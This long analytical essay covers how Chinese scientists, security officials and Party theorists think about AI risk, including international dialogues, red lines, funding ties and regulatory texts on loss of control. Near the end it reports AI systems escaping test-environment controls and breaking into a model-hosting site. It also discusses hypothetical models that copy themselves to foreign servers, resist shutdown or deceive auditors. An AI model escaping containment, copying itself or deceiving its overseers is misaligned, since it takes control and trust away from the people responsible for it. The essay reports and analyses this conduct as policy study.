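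Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). At the same gathering, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

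None of the reported terms limits how fast either country develops AI, requires inspections or relaxes the chip controls. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new American curbs on AI chips among the things that could still upset relations.

The agreements are evidence against step 4 of the containment argument, because a government that thought Americans had invented the danger would have little use for a hotline about AI incidents. They are weaker evidence about trust, because a hotline takes little effort to set up and is most useful between governments that suspect each other.

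### Which came first

Distrust of Anthropic came too late to explain why Chinese labs started without effective altruists. Zhipu is two years older than Anthropic, and the other three labs were all operating by the end of 2023. Amodei became prominent as an advocate of chip controls in early 2025. By then, all four labs had their founders, their funding and many of their staff.

Other kinds of distrust are older. The law on foreign nonprofits dates from 2017, and worries about foreign influence hampered the EA group at NYU Shanghai. The United States first imposed broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, months before Liang Wenfeng and Yang Zhilin started their companies. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) found that by August 2024 Beijing was giving AI safety a higher priority, but that its concerns were tied to geopolitical competition.

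But this older distrust doesn't seem to have spread to the idea of AI risk itself. When Lao Mein raised the subject with colleagues in or before 2023, they found it interesting and didn't call it an American plot. AI Era still described Amodei as "gentle and elegant" in 2026. Its readers may have liked him partly because Chinese versions of his essay often left out the passages on China.

Distrust has probably done more to keep the movements out since 2025. A few years ago, an engineer at a Chinese lab who took up effective altruism would have seemed eccentric. Now Chinese readers encounter the philosophy mainly in articles about Anthropic, which state media accuse of surveillance and hegemony, so people have a reason to avoid the label and perhaps the subject.

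The chip controls may also discourage safety research more directly. Moonshot's technicians cited their shortage of computing power as a reason not to study superintelligence, and the controls, which Anthropic defends, are one cause of it.

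## How Chinese scientists came to warn of catastrophe

Some of China's most senior computer scientists had been warning since about 2020 that AI might escape human control, so Chinese readers didn't need to learn this from Amodei. The scientists took part of their argument from books and papers by people close to effective altruism and rationalism, and effective altruism's largest funder later helped to pay for their meetings with Western colleagues. There is no public sign that any of them joined either movement.

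### A paper that followed Bostrom

Huang Tiejun was one of the first. He is a professor at Peking University and chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research institute founded in 2018. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a 2026 post on the writings of Huang and two other scientists, describes his 2015 article about a "superbrain", a machine that would match or surpass the human brain. Huang thought such a machine could work without rest, cooperate on any scale and improve itself. He was mostly hopeful, writing that a superbrain would be less narrow-minded than people and that humanity could merge into its evolution, though he admitted that nobody yet knew "whether we'll encounter angels or devils".

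By 2021 Huang was more worried. He and Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University and director of a large AI laboratory, wrote a paper with five colleagues on the risks of AGI and technical ways to control them. They described an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI keeps improving itself until it far surpasses people. Sheehan quotes their conclusion that without enough countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

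The argument is close to that of Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?" The Chinese authors' survey of ways to align an AGI is based on that book. They also cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Christiano and others, and *Life 3.0*, a book by the physicist Max Tegmark.

Huang, Gao and their colleagues named three sources of danger: people can't interpret what a model is doing, its algorithms and hardware may fail, and its "consciousness" may become uncontrollable. The 2026 post describes much of this as muddled. "Consciousness" sometimes means a humanlike ability to learn and sometimes a tendency to evade control. Huang, Gao and their colleagues also suggest using evolutionary algorithms to give AI human values, then abruptly conclude that only emulating a whole human brain on a computer would work.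 They were probably condensing Bostrom's chapter on giving an AI values, which also goes from evolution through reinforcement learning and the gradual build-up of values to brain emulation.

The paper acknowledged that AGI safety got little attention in China and recommended following the foreign debate. Zhang Hongjiang, then BAAI's chairman, joined Huang in endorsing the Chinese edition of Russell's *Human Compatible*, and discussed the book with Russell at a Chinese AI conference.

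### The statements of 2023

After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Chinese scientists began to sign international warnings. In March 2023 Huang signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Tegmark and Tallinn had co-founded the institute.

In May, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and several other Chinese academics and industry leaders signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit with funding from Open Philanthropy, published the statement. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that Zeng also warned the United Nations Security Council about possible extinction.

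In June BAAI held a full-day forum where prominent Chinese computer scientists discussed the safety of the most advanced AI with Western colleagues.

A paper from October 2023 committed its authors to more than a single sentence about extinction. Andrew Yao, probably China's most respected computer scientist, and Xue Lan, a leading scholar of technology policy, wrote it with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. Yao, Hinton and Bengio have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The paper warned that unchecked progress in AI could end in human extinction, and asked big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

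### The dialogues and their red lines

Later that month Yao and three other prominent Chinese computer scientists joined the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four meetings, held in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. Each produced a joint statement.

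In Oxford the scientists asked for coordinated work on AI safety and governance. In Beijing they agreed on specific red lines, under which developers should not build AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks. The signatories included Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu.

The Venice statement, which appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, proposes enforcing these limits by requiring developers to show their own governments that a system won't cross the red lines. Countries could refuse market access to developers that don't comply. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also includes independent audits, emergency plans and research into how countries could verify one another's safety claims. The red line on deception may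 be the hardest to enforce, because a model that deceives its developers could also deceive an auditor.

The Shanghai meeting, which Hinton attended, was about misalignment.

Governments don't have to follow any of these statements. Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the search company Baidu, said many governments, "including China", had used them as a source for policy. He gave no example, and the press release that quotes him, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, comes from an organisation that helped run the dialogues.

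### Six scientists, different fears

| Scientist | Main post | Main fear | Main proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman of BAAI | AI that outperforms people at everything by about 2045 | Build defences as energetically as capabilities |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of Shanghai AI Laboratory | Safety falling behind capabilities | Advance both at the same rate |
| Zhang Bo | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI | Systems that people already can't explain or control | A new type of AI, thorough testing and legal limits |
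| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua | A "new species" that eliminates humanity | Red lines, and a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Human extinction | International governance and safety tests |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Professor at Tsinghua | Extreme risks from the most advanced models | Joint scientific statements that governments can use |

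Zhang Bo's argument draws least on Bostrom. He helped to found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978 and judges modern systems from an engineer's perspective. "We have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary," he said in 2022. His reason was that nobody can fully explain or predict what a neural network does. He wants a "third generation" of AI that combines the explicit knowledge of early expert systems with the ability of today's systems to learn from data.

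But Zhang Bo also thinks intelligent machines need some freedom and initiative, so they can't be completely obedient. If he is right, his third generation won't entirely solve the problem either. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI safeguards, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

Zhou Bowen worked at IBM for more than a decade and later led AI at the retailer JD.com. He proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which progress should follow a 45-degree line on a graph of capabilities against safety. As a rule of thumb, this means labs should not build abilities faster than they learn to control them. The exact angle has little mathematical meaning, because neither quantity has a natural unit and the angle changes with the scale of the axes.

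Zhou may have got the idea from METR, which had published a similar graph shortly before. He has also acted on it, since Shanghai AI Laboratory does more safety research than almost any other organisation in China.

Huang's position has shifted. He signed the letter asking for a pause, and in 2025 he claimed, implausibly, that it had delayed GPT-5. But in the same interview he said the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, meaning that researchers should speed up defences rather than slow down AI. Elsewhere he has called for as much investment in managing risks as in development, though he doubted that anyone would invest that much. An equal split would give safety half of a research budget, compared with a third under the rule Yao signed. According to the 2026 post, Huang's own institute hasn't produced much safety research.

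Yao is the bluntest. He told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". At the same conference, Gao, who had co-written the paper about inevitable catastrophe, described AGI as a distant possibility.

In these statements the scientists talk about losing control and about human survival, and nothing they propose depends on longtermism.

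### Why officials listen to them

Chinese scientists find an audience through official positions in academies, state laboratories and the committees that advise ministries. Yudkowsky, by contrast, found his by writing essays that anyone could read and attack, and Open Philanthropy got OpenAI to listen by offering it a grant.

Sheehan explains that academics sit on most of China's government advisory bodies, while Chinese executives are less interested in public policy debates than American ones and less free to join them. By 2024, Gao was the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership. Yao spent thirty years at American universities before returning in 2004 to Tsinghua, where he created an elite undergraduate programme. Xi Jinping has publicly praised his work. Zeng sits on a national committee on AI governance and has served on a United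 Nations advisory body.

One phrase suggests how an idea can travel through these channels. In September 2021 an expert committee chaired by Xue Lan, which advises the Ministry of Science and Technology, asked developers to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same words in October 2023. Xi's drafters may have copied the committee, but Chinese leaders had been asking for "controllable" AI for years. Sheehan thinks they mostly meant that China should control its own technology.

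A scientist with an official post also has more to lose than a blogger. Prominent Chinese scientists generally avoid contradicting the Party and sometimes repeat what officials have told them to say. They can speak more freely on subjects where the leadership hasn't settled its view, which long included catastrophic AI risk. Some may want foreign colleagues to see them as visionaries. But the 2026 post draws mainly on Chinese sources, including many speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted in English, so the warnings weren't made only to impress foreigners.

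The same post suggests that the scientists' views are sometimes vague because they haven't been through the kind of argument found on LessWrong. A dean can be wrong for years without strangers publishing detailed rebuttals. The scientists' prestige also seems to influence ministries more than engineers. Graduates of Yao's programme have founded leading AI start-ups, yet Moonshot's technicians thought safety research overrated.

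### A safety institute without its own staff

Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023, and some Chinese scientists wanted China to have one too. Several said so at BAAI's conference in June 2024, in reply to Tegmark. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent the Chinese institute before the government had announced one.

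The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 on the fringes of an international AI summit in Paris. It is a coalition whose members include Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues think this structure spared the government from having to choose one institution over the others. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

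CnAISDA does much less than the British institute, which started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. In June 2025 it had no apparent budget or staff of its own, and its website was only in English. Some members test AI models, but the association exists mainly to represent China abroad. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now heads a centre at Tsinghua, said the association had government support but didn't specify which part of the government.

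Its founding document is nevertheless close to what the scientists had been asking for. The English version proposes scientific agreement on red lines and "early warning thresholds" for AI that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Chinese version calls for early warning but doesn't mention thresholds. It translates "existential risk" as *shengcunxing fengxian*, a usable translation of a term that had worried Todd in 2018.

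The association's name also changes with the audience. "Safety" comes before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

Based on dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues believe that the experts behind CnAISDA are genuinely worried about catastrophe and that the Party backs them largely to keep a place in international discussions. Oliver Guest, one of the three researchers, already had an interest in such discussions and had co-written a guide to organising them (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023, *International AI safety dialogues*). But the association's small resources fit the researchers' view, because a government mainly worried about dangerous models at home would probably have given it some staff to test them.

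### Self-improvement in 2026

By 2026 warnings were also coming from Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who was building the technology as a co-founder of Zhipu. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI that would also create new risks for human oversight.

Tang's position and Zhipu's plan for a "fully self-training" model are in tension with the Beijing red lines, which Zhipu's chief executive signed. The red lines forbid AI that improves itself autonomously, so a model that trains its successor might not cross them if people approve each step. Safety would then depend heavily on the people giving approval, who may understand less of each new version.

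A WIRED writer attended sessions on AI self-improvement at a conference in Beijing that year and published *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too*. Such headlines tend to exaggerate, but discussion of the subject had clearly spread beyond a few professors. When Anthropic researchers warned of human extinction in September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks.

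In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, as jacquesthibs reports. Gao and Huang had described the same scenario five years earlier. The journal's writers may have learned of it from them, from American essays, or both.

### How far outside effective altruism?

The Chinese scientists who reached these views made their careers outside EA, but the people who organised and paid for the dialogues were much closer to the movement.

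Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk worked with FAR.AI, an American AI safety nonprofit, to develop the Oxford meeting (*Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*). They later founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues. FAR.AI was the forum's fiscal sponsor until the forum became an independent nonprofit, as it announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

Heide had studied China at the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, according to his FAR.AI profile, *Fynn Heide*. GovAI began inside the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed. Another member of the forum's staff had interned at GovAI and co-founded the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago (*Isabella Duan*).

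Much of the money came from EA as well. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, lists two grants to the forum, totalling $1,167,513, that Open Philanthropy recommended. The Packard Foundation, which isn't part of the movement, lists another $450,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and 2026 in *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. Open Philanthropy recommended about 72% of this money, though the forum may have had other income. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, was a partner for the Venice meeting.

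Yao was talking about AI safety by about 2020, before the forum existed, and he was one of the main conveners of the dialogues, so none of this makes him a spokesman for American donors. EA money probably helped the scientists meet more often and agree on more precise demands, but it can't explain why Huang was writing about superhuman machines in 2015 or why Zhang Bo distrusts neural networks.

The scientists also had other ways to come across the arguments. Bit Wise (2024) notes in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* that several Chinese outlets quickly translate and analyse interviews with people like Bengio and Russell. Yao could hear the case for concern from fellow Turing Award winners, whose opinion of AI he had reason to respect regardless of his views on charity. Huang could read Bostrom without accepting a duty to do the most good, taking a giving pledge or looking for a job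 through 80,000 Hours. Ideas that began in or near the movements reached both men without either of them becoming a member.

Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, has much closer ties to EA than any of the six scientists. He co-wrote for 80,000 Hours and was a policy affiliate at GovAI. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he began in AI about ten years ago, at Tsinghua and a start-up that made deep-learning hardware, and that AlphaGo got him interested in how society should govern AI. Around 2019 he advised OpenAI on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. He then returned to Beijing, worked with BAAI on one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution, and founded Concordia around that time.

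Tse calls Concordia an "independent social enterprise". Its staff sit on national committees that set AI standards, advise government bodies and help companies write safety frameworks, including one written with Shanghai AI Laboratory. They bring Chinese and foreign experts together. When the interviewer compared Concordia to FAR.AI, Tse agreed that the two had much in common but stressed Concordia's role in national policy.

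Tse didn't say who pays for this work when he described the organisation. Its former name, Concordia Consulting, suggests that clients covered at least some of the cost. The law on foreign nonprofits would have made a grant like those to the Safe AI Forum hard to arrange. Tse's career is good evidence that people and ideas from EA reached Chinese AI safety, but it doesn't show that EA money reached Concordia.

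## AI risk as a matter of state security

Chinese officials share some of the scientists' fears, but they treat AI risk as part of national security. They group runaway AI with many other threats, including rumours, hackers, spies and foreign chip controls. Chinese makes this grouping easy because one word, *anquan* (安全), means both "safety" and "security".

### One word, two translations

Engineers who write in English usually distinguish safety from security. A nuclear plant needs safety measures to prevent a meltdown and security measures to keep out saboteurs. Chinese uses *anquan* for both, so a translator has to work out which one the speaker meant, and the choice can change who readers think is in danger.

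In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI should develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). The Chinese word translated as "safe", *anquan*, could equally be translated as "secure". "Safe" suggests reliable machines, while "secure" suggests an industry that foreigners can't sabotage or cut off from supplies. Xi also called for self-reliance at that meeting, so he may well have meant both.

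Official translators don't always translate *anquan* the same way. In its Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*, 2023), China asks countries to improve the *anquan*, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI. The official English version uses "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". Xi used almost the same formula in 2025, and English versions used "safety". The number of mentions of "AI safety" in translated speeches therefore depends partly on the translators' word choice.

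Context sometimes settles whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security". In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI, whose opening appears in Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026). One sentence contains *anquan* three times. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translates it as "national security", "AI security risks" and "high-level security". If the last two used "safety" instead, Chen would seem to be promising better tests for models. "Security" is the better translation because his ministry catches spies and he mentions national security first.

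The Chinese word *shikong* (失控) means loss of control, which many Western researchers fear. Xi used it in his July 2026 speech, which Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) quotes at length. A document that uses *shikong* is better evidence of concern about runaway AI than one that uses only *anquan*, but it is not conclusive, because *shikong* can also mean that the government has lost control of an industry.

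### How AI became a security matter

Xi introduced the "holistic national security concept" in April 2014, which covers far more than armies and borders. He named eleven fields, including the economy, culture, the environment and nuclear power, but not AI. Official lists have since grown to about twenty fields and now include AI, data, space and the deep sea.

China's leaders treated AI as a security matter well before the current alarm. In October 2018, Xi told the Politburo to study and prevent AI's potential risks to protect "the people's interests and national security". In May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT appeared, the Party's National Security Commission asked for better governance of AI security. *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (People's Daily, 2026) quoted Xi's 2018 remark and called AI a key variable in national security.

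The concept also sets priorities. The State Council Information Office's white paper *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025) calls the people's security the purpose of national security work, but it puts political security first and gives the Party absolute leadership. Political security means keeping the Party in power and the socialist system in place. The white paper's list of what security work should achieve begins with these two aims and ends with emerging fields, such as AI.

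Party doctrine holds that the Party represents the people, so officially, protecting the Party can't conflict with protecting the public. In practice it could. If an AI system at a state laboratory had a serious accident, telling the public would make people safer but embarrass the leadership.

Technological independence is another old theme. In *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, an essay for the concept's tenth anniversary, Chen praised Hong Kong's 2020 security law and the growth of security education, and called for more self-reliance in technology and better defences against sanctions in the years ahead. This helps explain why his list of AI's dangers two years later included American chip controls.

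### Chen's six dangers

Chen published the AI essay on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduces his list of dangers, which runs in this order:

1. Political security. Hostile forces can use deepfakes, AI-written articles and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply, in a country where more than 500 million people use AI products.
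2. Cyberattacks. Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make it much easier to find and exploit flaws in software.
3. Espionage and leaks. Foreign agencies gather secrets with AI, and careless Chinese users put sensitive data into foreign products.
4. Monopoly. Countries that lead in AI invoke national security to restrict exports, control standards and keep their models closed.
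5. Social governance. Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can amplify prejudice, automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible, and the law can't keep up.
6. War. AI is moving from a supporting role to a central one, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

Chen's list includes neither human extinction nor loss of control. Thorbecke, in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), notes that extinction is missing and summarises Chen's biggest worries as social stability, then cyberthreats. That is roughly right, but Chen calls his first worry political security and puts social governance fifth. His first fear, that enemies will use AI to turn people against the political system, is narrower than a fear of general disorder.

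Most of the list follows from Chen's job. He had already warned of cyberattacks, data leaks and AI-driven "cognitive warfare" in the same magazine in 2023, as Liu Zhen reported in the South China Morning Post. In July 2025 his ministry issued a public warning, covered in Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025). Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) summarises another essay, from April 2026, where Chen named six threats to China as a whole, including foreign-backed subversion, espionage and the technology contest between great powers. When he wrote the list five months later, he mostly fitted AI into categories he already used.

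Chen also ignored the American calls for a slower pace. Amodei's call had appeared the day before, but Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) found no sign that Chen had timed his essay to match it. The foreign ministry's complaint about "fearmongering" came a day later. An intelligence chief in another country might well write a similar list, so Chen's silence on extinction is good evidence of his ministry's priorities but weak evidence of the rest of the government's.

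His remedies could also help against other dangers. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen wants a platform for AI risk monitoring and early warning, stronger security reviews, more research on chips and software, and specific laws on AI research, development and use. The platform could help catch a runaway model if it were designed to look for one. A law covering research might matter more, because a dangerous system could do harm inside a lab before anyone releases it.

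### The official texts on loss of control

Other parts of the Chinese state do write about loss of control. The main text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, published under the CAC's guidance by TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards. (The committee translates *anquan* as "safety" in the framework's title and as "security" in its own name.)

TC260 published the first version in September 2024. In it, TC260 said nobody could rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The self-awareness risk is similar to the "consciousness" that worried Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen in 2021. But TC260 put this passage last in its list of risks, under ethics, after familiar problems such as bias.

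An expanded version followed in September 2025. In the new scenario, AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then gathers resources and copies itself. The new version also covers the danger that AI might help people build weapons of mass destruction, and adds the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". In an explanation on the CAC's website, experts wrote that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development. So the regulator whose magazine carried Chen's essay had already published a warning quite close to the Western idea of existential risk.

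The National Emergency Response Plan has more authority but less detail. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a revised version in February 2025 that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Chinese emergency law covers prevention and monitoring as well as response, so officials are supposed to prepare in advance. But the plan does not define an AI security incident, which could be a runaway model or a failure of software that many hospitals use.

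| Text | Who issued it | What it covers | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 | TC260, guided by the CAC | Future AI that copies itself and seeks power | Voluntary guidance |
| Expanded framework, 2025 | TC260 and partners, guided by the CAC | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Voluntary guidance |
| National Emergency Response Plan, 2025 | Central Committee and State Council | AI security incidents in general | Directs officials, not developers |
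| Revised Cybersecurity Law, in force January 2026 | National legislature | AI security in general | Binding law, with few specific duties for AI developers |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | The CAC and other agencies | "Operational loss of control" | Regulators' guidelines |

*AI Era Unleashes New Cybersecurity Imperatives* (Li, 2026) describes the revised law as the first to include a framework for AI security. The law's article on AI mostly commits the state to support research, monitor risks and improve supervision, so the most frightening scenarios are in the documents that developers can most easily ignore.

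The guidelines on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) are more practical. Reuters reports that developers must get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour and at recovering from it, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. "Operational loss of control" here probably includes ordinary failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong files and ignoring an order to stop, even if the agent does not seek power.

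China's strictest binding AI rules are about content. Before a company launches a public chatbot, it must filter the training data and test the model's answers against a list of 31 risks, many of them political. This encourages labs to treat safety as compliance. Because the government enforces these rules, it also has the staff and powers to make developers test whether a model tries to copy itself, if it decides such tests matter.

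### Four questions

| Question | State security | Existential risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What needs protection? | The Party's rule, the people, China's territory and its development | Humanity and its long-run potential |
| From whom or what? | Hostile forces, spies, rival powers and technical failures | Mainly the AI itself, and the people racing to build it |
| Who should protect it? | The state, led by the Party | Researchers, labs and governments |
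| What counts as success? | No serious incident while China keeps advancing in AI | No irreversible catastrophe, even if progress is slower |

In practice, people combine concern for the state with concern for humanity. Xi Jinping says AI should serve the well-being of all humanity, and Dario Amodei wants the United States to stay ahead of China. But the two concerns define success differently, which leads to quite different policies. Emergency planners monitor a danger, issue warnings, respond, recover and learn for the next time. This works for floods and would work for many AI accidents. Nobody recovers from extinction, so people who fear it want strong evidence that a system is safe before anyone builds it.

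Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, argues in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025) that the usual approach to AI risk pays too little attention to lasting consequences. He compares the danger to a "Chernobyl accident". His remedies include fixed safety thresholds, worst-case planning, backup systems and measures to stop harm from passing to later generations.

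Weng bases his argument on "bottom-line thinking", the Party's term for preparing for the worst. He makes a strong case for precaution without relying on longtermism or effective altruism. However, his article is a student's proposal that officials haven't adopted.

### Three cases

Suppose a fake video shows a dam cracking above a large city, and people die in the rush to leave. If a foreign enemy made the video, the case fits Chen's first danger almost exactly. Officials would order platforms to delete it, and the police would look for whoever posted it. The state might well stop the panic faster than a government with fewer powers over the internet.

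The same powers can also suppress true warnings. If the dam were cracking, the censors might delete the first genuine video of it. In January 2020 the police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading rumours after he told colleagues about a new disease.

An existential risk researcher would probably pay little attention to the panic, because the city would recover. That could be a mistake if such fakes became common, since people who no longer believe any alarming video are less likely to believe a real one about AI.

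If an unreleased Chinese model copied itself to rented servers in three countries, an existential-risk researcher would consider it an emergency. She would ask whether the copies resist shutdown and whether the lab's other models would do the same, and she would want training to stop until those questions were answered.

TC260 has given Chinese officials a description of this case as well. But an official used to Chen's list might first look for a hacker or a foreign agency, and treat the escape as a leak of Chinese technology. The official would then have a reason to keep it secret, while the copies ran on foreign servers that the Chinese police can't seize. The researcher might make the opposite mistake and interpret a badly configured test as an attempted takeover.

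Milder versions of this have already happened. Reuters reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026. A month earlier, OpenAI agents had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. Finding an escaped AI takes ordinary security skills, whatever its goals, so the Chinese emphasis on cyber defence is an advantage here.

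In the last case, the AI system stays under human control. A provincial official tells it to search millions of messages, find everyone who has complained about him and block their loan applications, and it does exactly as he asks.

Chinese security officials would object if the official who gave the order were a spy, and the Party's anti-corruption investigators might arrest him for abusing his office. But if the national leadership gave the same order against its own critics, officials could call it a matter of political security.

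The existential-risk researcher might miss the problem for a different reason. The system pursues its user's aims, so by the usual definition it is aligned, and nobody has lost control of it. Some effective altruists worry that a small group could use obedient AI to seize power permanently, and in *The Precipice* Ord counts an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe. A few thousand people being unable to get a loan in one province is a far smaller harm. Those people would need a court that could rule against the official. China has had a strict law on personal data since 2021, but its courts answer to the Party.

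## Marxist and people-centred doctrine on AI

Party theorists ask who owns AI and whom it serves, and they answer in Marxist terms that Chinese students learn in compulsory politics classes. They worry less about spies and hackers than the security ministry does. Marxist terms are easier to apply to an AI that a company misuses than to one that nobody controls, though a few official writers have tried to apply them to the second case.

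### Marx at a delivery company

Productive forces are the people, tools and knowledge that a society uses to produce things. At a food delivery company, they include the riders, their scooters and the AI that assigns orders. Relations of production are the arrangements under which people use those forces. In this example, the company, not the riders, owns the AI, and managers decide how much of the gain from faster routes goes into riders' pay. Marx thought that productive forces tend to grow, and that relations that hold them back eventually give way.

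Alienation happens when something people have made comes to rule them. In 1844 Marx wrote that the worker's product confronts the worker "as a power independent of the producer". That description would fit delivery riders whose past trips trained the AI and who now race to meet its deadlines. The alternative is for the human being to be the subject (*zhuti*), who sets aims and makes judgements instead of following a machine's instructions.

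Xi Jinping introduced the phrase "new quality productive forces" in September 2023 to describe growth that comes from advanced technology rather than from more workers and capital. AI is the standard example. Marxists regard growth in the productive forces as progress, so an official who uses the phrase has endorsed AI before discussing any of its risks.

Yang Jianlei (2026) applies the older terms to AI in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, written for the Party theory magazine *Red Flag Manuscripts*. Yang describes AI as a new tool for freeing and developing the productive forces, not as "digital life" or an all-powerful black box, and writes that it has no will, values or moral responsibility of its own.

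If AI is only a tool, any harm it does must come from the people who own, direct or misuse it. Capitalist companies direct it for profit, whereas the Party says it represents the whole people. On this reasoning, China should develop AI quickly under the Party's leadership. Official writers rarely set out the whole argument in one place. Yang treats AI as only a tool and credits China's political system with the ability to concentrate resources and protect slow, risky research. A Chinese essay summarised in ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* blames the "profit-driven impulses of capital" for online violence, echo chambers and political dysfunction, and presents DeepSeek as the alternative.

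DeepSeek is an odd example of socialism, because it is a private company. Official writers are also inconsistent about ownership when they discuss America. Zhou Li (2026) mentions in *从技术变革到全球治理* that the US Treasury Secretary has been pressing leading AI companies to consider placing about 5% of their shares in a vehicle chosen by the government. A Marxist might welcome that as a small step towards public ownership, but Zhou Li presents it as a sign that Washington treats AI as a national security tool.

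### "People-centred" and "human-centred"

Chinese texts on AI mostly use the phrase *yi ren wei ben* (以人为本), literally "taking people as the root", which translators usually render as "people-centred" or "people-oriented". *Ren* means a person, or human beings, while Xi's slogan for policy in general, *yi renmin wei zhongxin*, uses *renmin*, which means the people as a political body. A translator could therefore defend "human-centred" for the AI texts, and the difference from Western ethics has to come from how officials use the phrase.

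In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China asked all countries to adopt a people-centred approach (*yi ren wei ben*) to AI, with the common well-being of humanity as the goal. Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) reports that China has since sponsored a United Nations resolution on helping countries build up their AI, published plans for doing so, and promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Most of this is about giving poorer countries access to AI, so in Chinese foreign policy, AI fails to be people-centred mainly when rich countries keep it to themselves.

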